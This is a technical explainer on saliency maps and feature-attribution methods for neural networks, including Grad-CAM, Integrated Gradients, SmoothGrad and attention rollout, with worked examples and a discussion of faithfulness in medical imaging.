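# Saliency maps and feature importance as explanations of neural networks, with a comparison to LIME and SHAP in medical imaging

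## What a saliency map shows and what would make it an explanation

A saliency map, or heatmap, colours each part of an input, usually a picture, by a score for its importance to one prediction by a neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read the reason for a diagnosis off those numbers. Researchers have therefore built methods that compute an explanation after training (a "post-hoc" explanation). In medical imaging, these explanations are usually heatmaps.

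In *CheXNet*, a well-known early case, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a network on a public collection of chest X-rays. For each new film, it outputs a probability of pneumonia and a heatmap over the image. In one example, the network correctly diagnoses a patient with pneumonia in the left lower and right upper lobes of the lungs. In the caption, a radiologist writes that the network detected the disease in those two lobes "to arrive at the pneumonia diagnosis". This is a causal claim, but the heatmap only shows where certain numbers inside the network were large. Further evidence is needed to show that those regions led to the diagnosis, or which of their features did.

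### From pixels to a score

To a computer, an X-ray is a grid of brightness values. Rajpurkar and colleagues shrank each film to 224 by 224 pixels before giving it to CheXNet, their 121-layer convolutional network. A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. Each filter produces a feature map, a new and often coarser grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to those feature maps, and so on through the network. Early filters respond to basic elements such as edges, and later ones to more intricate patterns (Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman, 2024, *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*). Feature maps can be turned into a heatmap because they roughly preserve location,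 so the top left corner of a map corresponds to the top left of the film. CheXNet's heatmap is a weighted sum of the last feature maps, stretched to the size of the film.

The other common design is the vision transformer. It cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Every layer then updates each patch's list with information from the other patches. By the late layers, a patch's list no longer describes only its own piece of the film, so a map drawn from those lists needs some care. (Convolutional networks mix information across the image too, only more gradually.)

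Both designs compute a score, or logit, for each class, and a last step converts the scores into probabilities. Many methods explain the score rather than the probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) justified this choice by pointing out that when the class probabilities must sum to 1, the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others have fallen.

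The last idea needed is the gradient. For a given pixel, it is the rate at which the class score changes when that pixel changes very slightly and all the others stay fixed. If the gradient at a pixel is 0.5, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. Close to a particular image $I_0$, the gradients of all the pixels together give a linear approximation of the network,

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

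where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds $w$ for every pixel in one pass. The approximation can be poor for larger changes, and covering up half a lung is a large change.

A feature attribution scores the parts of one input, such as a single film, for one prediction, and a saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as a picture. Feature importance describes how much a model relies on a feature over a whole dataset. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that predicts outcomes in critical care from patients' characteristics. Feature importance gives age one fixed score, while feature attribution gives it a separate score for each patient. Feature importance suits variables like age better than it suits pixels, since the same pixel may show a rib in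 one patient and lung tissue in the next.

### What "important" can mean

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show with simple arithmetic how two reasonable meanings of the word can disagree. A model predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

Suppose the person puts $100,000 into $x_1$ and $1,000 into $x_2$, for a predicted total of $115,000. An extra dollar adds $10 to the total if it goes into $x_2$ but only $1.05 if it goes into $x_1$, so $x_2$ is more important if "important" means that the output is sensitive to the feature. But $x_1$ is more important if the word means how much the feature contributed, because it accounts for $105,000 of the total and $x_2$ for only $10,000.

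Measuring a contribution also requires a baseline. For an investment, zero dollars is a natural choice. The choice is less obvious for an X-ray, because a black image can represent air rather than an absence of information.

A network's sensitivity to its input can vanish when the network is most confident. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) computed saliency maps for ten images of a handwritten zero, the five that a network classified most confidently and the five it classified least confidently. For the most confident five, the gradients were close to zero and the maps were nearly blank. The pen strokes presumably still had a good deal to do with the answer, but no tiny change to them would have altered it.

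Another meaning is that the output falls when someone removes the feature. In the investment example this gives the same answer as contribution, because the model only adds things up, but in a network the two can differ. For example, a network might report pneumonia if it finds a white patch in either lung. If a film has patches in both, masking either lung alone barely changes the score, but masking both makes it fall sharply. A method that removes one region at a time would therefore rate each lung as unimportant. Ancona and colleagues saw something similar when they deleted pixels from a handwritten zero in the order that two methods ranked them. At first, the pixels chosen by one-at-a-time removal had more effect. After about 20 deletions, the pixels chosen by integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the image, had more effect. They suggest that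 pixels in the empty centre of the digit have little effect individually but a large effect together.

Clinicians may well take "important" in another sense, to mean that the feature is real evidence of disease. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease whose prevalence is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model compares each patient's reading with what is normal for their age. Age therefore improves the prediction, although age alone carries no information about who has the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Many popular methods assign importance to suppressors, including LIME and SHAP, which work by altering the input. Haufe and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot identify which features are associated with the disease.

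That seems right, and it is a strong objection to reading a heatmap as a fact about patients. It is less clearly an objection to reading one as a fact about the model, which would predict worse without age, though Haufe and colleagues doubt that "using a feature" is well defined in such cases. Conversely, a hospital's marker in the corner of a film may predict the label in the training data, because that hospital treats sicker patients, without being evidence of pneumonia in anyone. A model can depend heavily on such a feature, called a shortcut, and an accurate attribution would then have to score it highly.

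### Four standards for an explanation

People want different things from a heatmap. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), a group at the US Food and Drug Administration, propose four criteria for medical devices in *Evaluating Explainability*. In this report's terms, these are faithfulness, plausibility, stability and usefulness.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, requires a faithful heatmap to mark all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. An explanation can reproduce the model's answers without being faithful. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she discusses, so an explanation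 based on race could match the model's predictions fairly well even though the model never uses race. Rudin also argues that no separate explanation can be completely faithful, since it would then simply be the model. A heatmap that omits things may still be right about what it includes, but users need some way to tell when it is.

Plausibility is how well the explanation matches what a human expert would expect. Lago and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights the parts of the lungs where a radiologist would look for signs of pneumonia. The easiest form of plausibility to measure is localisation, the overlap between the highlighted region and an expert's outline of the lesion.

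Not everyone treats plausibility as a core standard. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, lists faithfulness, stability and usefulness to people as the core criteria and leaves plausibility out. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* calls it important but not indispensable in biomedicine, where faithfulness has to come first. Ancona and colleagues point out that people who judge maps by eye favour the ones that fit their expectations, and so may mark down a method that reflects the network more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that an explanation that convinces people without being faithful may be the worst case.

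Stability is how little an explanation changes when nothing relevant has changed, for instance when someone reruns the method or adds slight noise to the image. Lago and colleagues tested two heatmap methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, on a network that detects lesions in synthetic mammograms. When they lowered the simulated radiation dose and rotated the images, the network's accuracy held steady but the heatmaps shifted noticeably. Some of that shift could be faithful to the network, which can reach the same answer from different pixels at a lower dose. The result on plausibility is easier to interpret. Ablation CAM's maps matched the true lesions much better than Eigen CAM's, and because both methods were applied to the same network, the difference must come from the methods.

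An explanation is useful if it helps a person do a task better. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), an early user study, half the participants saw saliency maps with their example images and half did not. Those who saw the maps answered correctly more often, 60.7 per cent of the time, but performance was still generally low. Usefulness also depends on the task, because an engineer looking for faults and a radiologist looking for a tumour need different things from the same map.

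A heatmap can meet some of these standards and badly fail another. Suppose a network has learned to predict pneumonia from the hospital marker alone. A faithful heatmap would highlight the corner of the film where the marker appears. It would be perfectly stable if the marker were always there, and very useful to the engineer, but any radiologist would find it absurd. A heatmap of the same network that highlighted the lung would look much better but would hide the fault.

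Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this split in brain MRI, in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained networks to distinguish three types of tumour on 3,064 images from 233 patients, with tumour outlines drawn by radiologists. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a method that weights a layer's feature maps by their gradients. Some networks had an extra training objective that rewarded heatmaps that move with the image when someone flips or crops it. This improved localisation. The hottest pixel fell inside the tumour in 36.02 per cent of cases, up from 27.24, and the share of all heat inside the tumour rose from 11.17 to 18.01 per cent.

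Faithfulness showed no such trend. Akter and colleagues measured it with three tests that remove or restore parts of the image in order of their heat. The new training scored better on one test, the old training scored better on another, and both scored 0.57 on the third. The study is a clear example of localisation improving without a consistent gain in faithfulness, but it covers only one dataset, one network design and one random seed, so it cannot show how often this happens.

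For pituitary tumours, both versions of the network were right more than 94 per cent of the time, yet the hottest pixel lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13 per cent of cases. The networks may have relied on something else, since earlier work had shown that cues outside the tumour, such as the choice of slice, predict tumour type in this dataset. Or they may have used the tumour and Grad-CAM put the heat in the wrong place. A localisation score cannot show whether the model or the map is at fault. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) recommends reading heatmaps as evidence of spatial correspondence and not as a complete account of how the model decides, which fits this case.

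### Where, but not why

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only which pixels the network used, not what it did with them. Rudin illustrates this with a photograph of a Siberian husky whose heatmaps for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Rudin adds that papers tend to show the map for the correct class only, so readers rarely see the similarity.

The gap matters in radiology because one region can hold several kinds of evidence. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* notes that a patchy white area in the lung can indicate pneumonia but also many other conditions. Heat over that area does not show whether the network responded to its brightness, texture or outline. Another of CheXNet's published examples is a patient with a collapsed lung and a chest tube. The caption credits the network with detecting the abnormal lung.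 But a chest tube treats a collapsed lung, so it normally sits in the same side of the chest, and a network could learn to recognise the tube instead. Heat on that side would be consistent with either explanation. Bhati and colleagues note that the simplest gradient maps do not even show whether a pixel supports the class or counts against it.

Heatmaps also don't show how regions combine. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of two coins lands heads. Seeing one coin doesn't help you predict the outcome, which depends on whether the two differ. One score per coin cannot express that. Ancona and colleagues point out more generally that one number per feature is too little to describe interactions. A radiologist who reasons that a shadow matters because the other lung is clear is using this kind of relation. A heatmap could at most colour both places,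 without showing how one affects the meaning of the other.

### Origins

The term "saliency map" comes from the study of vision, where it refers to the parts of a scene that first draw a person's eye. It was applied to neural networks through attempts to see what they had learned. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues searched for the input image that most strongly activates a chosen unit of a network, and in 2010 Baehrens and colleagues used gradients to explain individual decisions of simpler classifiers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of a photograph and recorded how the classifier's output changed. A month later Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, dropped the sign and displayed the result as an image-specific class saliency map. Their network had learned 1,000 categories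 from 1.2 million labelled photographs, without information about where the objects were. They expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, and entered the maps in a contest for locating objects. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 for the winner, which was trained with locations. The result was impressive for a method trained without them, but the contest tested localisation and did not measure faithfulness.

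## How saliency maps are computed from gradients and activations

The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues is the simplest kind of saliency map, and many later methods are attempts to fix its flaws. Some average gradients taken at many points. Others change how the gradient passes back through the network, or stop partway and compute the map from feature maps or attention weights.

### The plain gradient and SmoothGrad

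The plain gradient answers a narrow question: how fast would the class score $S_c$ change if one pixel became very slightly brighter? Backpropagation gives one such number for each colour channel of each pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's coordinates and $k$ is its colour channel. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as one training step on a single image.

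A gradient map usually looks like scattered specks, denser over the object. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, considered two explanations. The network may really depend on scattered pixels, or the gradient may fluctuate so sharply between similar images that its value at any one image means little. To check, they gradually changed a photograph into a copy with noise too faint to see, and tracked the gradient at one pixel. The gradient changed a great deal, even though the network classified every image along the way correctly. This supports the second explanation, in which the map accurately records the gradient but the gradient isn't very informative, though the published example covers only one pixel.

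Their remedy is to average. SmoothGrad makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and takes the mean:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_m), \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the score is on average across images close to the original, while the plain gradient measures sensitivity only at the original. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps with a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies, which require 50 backward passes. They judged clarity by eye because they had no independent record of what the network used. VarGrad, a variant, takes the variance of the maps from the noisy copies instead of their mean.

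SmoothGrad's noise can push pixels outside the range that real images occupy, for example below black, where the network's gradients tell us little about real images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that this adds further noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion of up to 12.62 per cent. The problem should be worst for pixels at the ends of the range. If a pixel in the dark border of an X-ray is exactly black, half of the noisy copies will make it darker than black.

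### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A gradient is a rate, and people often want an amount. The obvious conversion is to multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value:

$$A_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, this "input times gradient" is exactly the feature's contribution, like the $105,000 that the first investment added in the earlier example. In a deep network, it is the contribution each pixel would make if the network were linear with the slopes it has at this image. It takes no more computation than the plain gradient. The maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, because an edge in the image produces an edge in the product. They also note that a pixel with value 0 can never show up in the map. If 0 encodes black and a network correctly recognises a black ball on a white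 background, the ball will be missing from the map.

Multiplication does not help when the gradient itself is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from then on. If the baseline is 0 and the input is $x = 2$, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only $x$ could have caused the change. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient and input times gradient are both 0. This is called saturation, and the nearly blank maps of the handwritten zeros showed the same loss of sensitivity. SmoothGrad barely helps. With noise at 20 per cent of the range from 0 to 2, fewer than 1 in 100 noisy copies fall below $x = 1$, where the gradient is not zero, so the average gradient is only about 0.006.

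Integrated Gradients looks at the whole route from the baseline to the input. For an image $x$ and a baseline $x'$, it averages the gradient along the straight line between them, then multiplies by the distance that each pixel has travelled:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the route and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, which equals the whole change in output. The attributions over all pixels always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so the method divides the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score among the pixels. This property is one of several axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues use to justify the method.

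In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced images, each a brighter version of the last if the baseline is black. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the right total. They recommend checking this every time and adding steps if the total is off. That makes the method much slower. In a recent benchmark of eight networks, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, measured an average of 480 milliseconds per map, against 32 for the plain gradient. (They also measured 21 for SmoothGrad, less than for the single gradient that it averages, so the smaller differences probably reflect the software more than the arithmetic.)

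The baseline should be chosen as carefully as the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues want its score to be near zero, so that the attributions explain the image's own score. They show that this isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and traces of the altered photograph would then appear in the map. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal, and use a black image for photographs of objects. Random noise would also qualify, but black may give cleaner edges.

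A black baseline is less suitable for X-rays. Each pixel's attribution is scaled by its difference from the baseline, so a pixel that matches the baseline gets zero attribution however the network uses it. When a lung collapses, the air around it appears as a dark area on the film, which is evidence of the collapse, but the darkest pixels in that area get little or no attribution.

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline to explain a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions fell on a few small spots that matched visible lesions. They were negative inside each lesion and positive around its edge, and the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. That may be right, but the attributions measure the effect of changing from black to the actual colour, so a different baseline could reverse some of their signs.

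### Changing the backward pass

Another family of methods alters backpropagation instead of the image. Most convolutional networks pass the output of each layer through a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In ordinary backpropagation, the gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvolution method of Zeiler and Fergus ignores this input and blocks the gradient if the gradient itself is negative. Guided backpropagation passes the gradient back only if both the input and the gradient are positive.

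| Number entering the ReLU | Gradient arriving from above | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation keeps only paths along which every active unit pushes the score up. It needs one backward pass and produces crisp pictures that show fur, eyes and outlines. However, the result is no longer the gradient of anything, so it's hard to say what it measures. The pictures also depend very little on the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) showed online workers maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object, and asked which one each map depicted. With guided backpropagation, the workers were right only 44 per cent of the time. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and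 Carin, 2020) cites work showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, and that its maps stay convincing even when the network's weights are random.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and hands it back layer by layer. Each unit divides its share, called relevance, among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. In the basic version,

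$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon}\, R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$, $z_j$ is the total input to $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a unit with relevance 8 received 3 from one neighbour and 1 from another, they get 6 and 2. The question is how to divide the score itself, with no explicit baseline, and the cost is again one backward pass.

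Draelos and Carin note that basic LRP is equivalent to input times gradient, except that the ratio of output to input replaces the slope at each nonlinearity. For a ReLU, that ratio is 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is the same as the slope. So in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, basic LRP and input times gradient give the same map, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. Basic LRP also has the saturation problem. In the example above, it gives $x$ a relevance of 0 and assigns the whole output to the constant 1 in the formula. The equivalence doesn't cover LRP's other rules, which treat positive and negative contributions differently.

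DeepLIFT does use an explicit baseline. It runs both the image and the baseline through the network and records how much each unit changed. On the way back, it replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with the ratio of the two changes:

$$m = \frac{g(z) - g(z')}{z - z'}$$

where $g$ is the nonlinearity, $z$ is its input for the image and $z'$ its input for the baseline. In the saturation example, the number entering the ReLU is $1 - x$, which falls from 1 to −1. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is therefore 0.5, and after the two minus signs in the formula cancel, multiplying by the change in $x$ gives $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. This matches Integrated Gradients for the price of two forward passes and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues call such ratios discrete gradients and object that they don't combine across layers the way true gradients do, so two networks that always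 give the same outputs can get different maps.

### Heatmaps from feature maps

The smooth red and blue heatmaps common in medical papers mostly come from methods that compute importance at a late convolutional layer rather than at the input pixels. Each feature map in that layer is a small grid, so these methods enlarge the result to the size of the image.

The original method, class activation mapping (CAM), works for networks that end in a particular way. The network averages each of its last feature maps $A^k$ down to a single number, then adds up those numbers with one weight $w_k^c$ for each map and class. Leaving out a constant, the score is

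$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. Swapping the order of the sums shows that the bracket on the right is what cell $(i,j)$ contributes to the score, and this bracket is the CAM heatmap. It needs no backward pass, because the weights are already in the network. CheXNet's pneumonia heatmaps are of this kind. A network with a different ending needs rebuilding and retraining first, which can cost accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues report a classification error of 33.40 per cent for a common network rebuilt in this way, against 30.38 for the original.

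Grad-CAM removes the restriction by using gradients as the weights. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a chosen layer, averages the gradients within each feature map to get one weight $\alpha_k^c$, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

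Grad-CAM shows where an image contains features that tend to raise a given class's score. It needs one forward pass and only part of a backward pass, because backpropagation can stop at the chosen layer.

A grid of two by two cells is enough to show what happens. Suppose the layer has two feature maps, or channels. Channel one has the value 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, and its mean gradient is 0.5. Channel two has the value 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, and its mean gradient is −1. Then

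$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 1\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the top left cell is nonzero, with the value 2. The bottom right cell held equally strong evidence against the class, but on the finished map it looks the same as the two cells with no evidence either way. If this were a chest film, a radiologist would see the region that suggested pneumonia but not the one that counted against it. Evidence can also cancel out before negative values are set to zero. If channel two had its 2 at the top left instead, that cell would be $2 - 2 = 0$ and the whole map would be blank.

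Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they wanted to locate objects, and these values tend to belong to other objects in the picture. Keeping them raised the localisation error from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. Reversing the sign of the gradients shows the evidence against a class, and in this example it leaves only the bottom right cell. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation.

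The last step enlarges the grid, usually by interpolating between cell centres. In the example, the value 2 sits at the centre of the top left quarter and fades to zero at the centres of the neighbouring quarters, so the highlighted area extends three quarters of the way across the image. Real grids are finer but still coarse. A film of 224 by 224 pixels often ends up as a 7 by 7 grid, and if the original film was 35 centimetres wide, each cell is 5 centimetres across. A lung nodule 1 centimetre wide fills about 3 per cent of a cell, and the heatmap cannot show where in the cell it lies. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected a similar problem when their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles, even with a 14 by 14 grid.

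Averaging the gradients causes a less visible problem, which is the subject of Draelos and Carin's paper. A channel can raise the score in one place and lower it in another, and the average hides this. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

where $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. It costs the same as Grad-CAM. To see the difference, suppose that channel one's gradient is −1 at the top left and 1 in the other three cells. The mean is still 0.5. Suppose that channel two's gradient is 2 at the bottom right and −2 in the others, so that the mean is still −1. Grad-CAM gives the same map as before, with all the heat at the top left. HiResCAM gives $4 \times (-1) = -4$ at the top left and $2 \times 2 = 4$ at the bottom right. After the cut at zero, all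 the heat is in the opposite corner.

HiResCAM is correct in this case if the network ends in a single fully connected layer, which multiplies every cell of every feature map by its own weight and adds the results. The two products are then the terms that the network adds to get its score. Draelos and Carin prove that for such networks, HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer highlights only places that increase the score. The proof doesn't extend to networks with several layers after the feature maps. It also applies only to cells of the grid, and it doesn't establish which pixels mattered, because each cell draws on a patch of the image that is usually much larger than the cell.

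Many medical networks average their feature maps and then apply one fully connected layer. CheXNet has this design, and so do the standard versions of ResNet and DenseNet, two of the most widely used families of convolutional network. In these networks, every cell of a channel has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses no information. Draelos and Carin show that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then produce identical heatmaps.

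Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, had a different complaint, that Grad-CAM loses small or repeated objects. In their example, three channels respond to three parts of a picture and cover 15, 4 and 2 cells of an 80-cell grid. The gradient is 1 wherever a channel is active and 0 elsewhere. Averaging gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part nearly vanishes although the network responds to it just as strongly. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

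$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{g_{ij}^2}{2g_{ij}^2 + \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\, g_{ij}^3}\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right), \qquad g_{ij} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The fraction comes from second and third derivatives, which take this simple form because the method uses the exponential of the class score, $Y_c = e^{S_c}$, instead of the score itself. The method still needs only one backward pass. Its advantage on scans with several lesions of different sizes depends on gradients that vanish wherever the channel is inactive. In the networks just described, the gradient is the same in every cell, so a lesion's size already has no effect on its channel's weight.

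The fraction can also become unstable when its denominator is close to zero. In a convolutional network, the feature maps have normally been through a ReLU and contain no negative numbers, so the denominator stays safely positive wherever the gradient is positive. A transformer's patch lists can contain negative numbers, which can bring the denominator close to zero. Nishankar and colleagues measured how far the maps moved when they changed the image slightly, with lower scores meaning steadier maps. On a convolutional network, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 and Grad-CAM scored 0.27. On a standard vision transformer, Grad-CAM++ scored 17.18 and Grad-CAM scored 1.94. A few extreme images account for much of the 17.18 average, but the researchers trace the problem to the denominator and find no such gap in transformers that limit attention to local windows.

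Grad-CAM's maps are specific to a class but coarse. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied them, pixel by pixel, with the maps from guided backpropagation, which are finer but not class-specific. When shown the combined maps, called Guided Grad-CAM, the online workers named the right object 61 per cent of the time. The fine detail still comes from guided backpropagation, so combining the maps does not make that detail more trustworthy.

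### Attention maps in transformers

Heatmaps can also be made from a vision transformer's attention weights. These weights are positive, add up to 1 and set how much information each patch takes in from the others in each layer. Many transformers add a class token, an extra list of numbers that collects information from the patches. The network computes its scores from this token. The simplest attention map shows how much weight the class token gives to each patch in the last layer, where information from different patches has already mixed.

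Attention rollout tries to trace the mixed information back to the original patches. Let $A_l$ be the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over the layer's attention heads (parallel sets of weights). Each layer also adds its input to its output, so a patch keeps some of its own information. Rollout represents this by mixing the table half and half with the identity matrix $I$, and multiplies the results together:

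$$R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)\,R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

In rollout, the class token's row in the final table is the saliency map. Suppose a network has two layers and two patches. In the first layer, the class token attends only to itself, and patch two attends only to patch one. In the second layer, the class token attends only to patch two. The last-layer map gives patch two all the weight. Rollout leaves half the weight with the class token and gives one quarter to each patch, because half of what patch two passed on came from patch one.

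Rollout needs only a forward pass and some matrix multiplication. However, the fixed half-and-half mixture is a convenient assumption, and the method doesn't account for what information the patches carry. Given the weights, it shows where information could have come from, but not whether that information raised or lowered a score.

It also involves no class. The breast MRI network in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* chooses between malignant, benign and no lesion, and for a given scan an attention map is the same for all three. It would be a mistake to read it as the reason for "malignant". Grad-CAM would give three maps. Gradient-weighted attention methods restore the link to a class by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. A common form keeps the positive gradients and averages over the $H$ heads:

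$$\bar{A}^c = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_h \odot \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_h}\right)$$

Grad-SAM averages such products across the network. Gradient Attention Rollout includes the gradients in the layer-by-layer multiplication, and GMAR weights each attention head by the size of its gradients. All of these methods need a backward pass. In the MRI study, averaging the class-specific methods over the three classes considerably reduced their advantage over plain attention maps, so part of that advantage had come from class information.

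Many newer transformers lack the parts that these methods require. Nishankar and colleagues tested seven and could apply rollout to only one, because the other six have no class token. The same was true of AttnLRP, a version of LRP with special rules for attention. Grad-CAM runs on all seven if the patches are arranged back into a grid, but the choice of layer matters. In a standard vision transformer, the scores depend only on the class token after the last block, so the patch gradients there are zero and the map would be empty. The usual solution is to take the gradients at the input to the last block.

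### Explaining a segmentation

So far, the number to explain has been a class score. A segmentation network, which outlines lesions, produces a score for every pixel, or every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) of a scan, and these scores must be combined into one number before computing the gradient. Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, compare ways to do this on brain MRI. Adding up the scores of all voxels produces a confusing map that mixes the influences on every lesion and on the healthy background. Adding up only the scores above a threshold gives a map for lesions in general. To explain why the network outlined a particular lesion, they use only the voxels inside that lesion's outline, $\Omega$.

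Their version of SmoothGrad averages over those voxels as well as over 50 noisy copies of the scan:

$$M_\Omega[v] = \frac{1}{N|\Omega|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{v'\in\Omega}\frac{\partial y(x_n)[v']}{\partial x_n[v]}$$

where $y(x_n)[v']$ is the score at output voxel $v'$ for noisy copy $x_n$. The average has a drawback. Each output voxel depends mainly on input close to it, so in a large lesion most of the gradients at any given spot are near zero, and large lesions get systematically fainter maps. Spagnolo and colleagues therefore replace the average over the lesion with the single strongest gradient at each spot, keeping its sign. This makes lesions of different sizes comparable but is much more expensive. One backward pass per noisy copy is enough for the average, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The strongest value requires a separate gradient for each output voxel,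 and a typical lesion of about 93 voxels would need some 4,650 backward passes.

These lesions look bright on FLAIR scans and can look dark on MPRAGE scans. In the FLAIR maps, the gradients were positive inside the lesion and negative around it, so a brighter lesion or darker surroundings would have raised the score. In the MPRAGE maps, the pattern was reversed and weaker. The network seems to rely on contrast with the surrounding tissue, and a separate test supported this. When the researchers blanked out everything outside the lesion, one of the networks missed many lesions it had found before. It found all of them again only after the researchers restored 7 millimetres of tissue around each one.

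### Choices that change the picture

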